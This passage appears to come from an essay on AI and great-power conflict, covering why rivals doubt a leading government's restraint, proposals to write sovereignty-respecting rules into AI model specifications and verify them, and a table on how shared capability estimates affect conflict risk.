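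The *type shift problem* is that governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. Suppose the rival is certain that the lead will be decisive and 80% sure that the present American government would show restraint. If it also thinks there is a 40% chance that a restrained government will become aggressive before the lead arrives, the chance of restraint falls to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so u is 0.52 and the rival attacks. More information about the present government wouldn't reassure the rival much, because its main doubt is about a future one.

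Patell and Guest point out that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as evidence of American state power. A government making promises about AI might therefore also have to reassure its rival about private companies it does not control.

Patell and Guest put more hope in *foreclosure guarantees*, measures that would make trampling difficult even for a government that wanted it. One option they examine is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI model should behave. Delaney describes a stronger version, in which the model must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and must also block attempts to build a new AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would bind itself so tightly. Patell and Guest think restraint would be hard to make credible if a rival were certain that the United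 States alone would get powerful new capabilities.

Such a guarantee would need verification, which is different from forecasting. A rival would have to check that the rule was in the model, that it worked, and that nobody had removed it. Brundage thinks special hardware might one day confirm that certain properties of an AI system have not changed, without revealing its other properties. The rival would then have evidence about what the leader could do, so it would not have to guess what the leader wanted.

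The table summarises how accurate estimates that both governments share would affect each source of conflict.

| Source of conflict | Effect of better shared estimates on the risk |
|---|---|
| A government overrates its rival's lead | Lower it |
| A government does not know how far ahead its rival's unreleased models are | May raise it by revealing the lead |
| The two disagree about whether a lead is decisive, but both think it probably isn't | Lower it, because the leader learns how much to concede |
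| Both wrongly think a lead is decisive | Lower it |
| Both rightly think a lead is decisive | Leave it alone |
| Both wrongly think a lead is ordinary | Raise it |
| One side misjudges how far the other would go | Lower it, though resolve is hard to estimate |
| Intelligence agencies report that a rival has crossed a red line when it hasn't | Lower it |
| Sabotage pays whatever the other side does | Leave it alone, or raise it by showing where to strike |
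| A rival does not trust the winner to show restraint | Leave it alone unless both sides can verify a binding limit |
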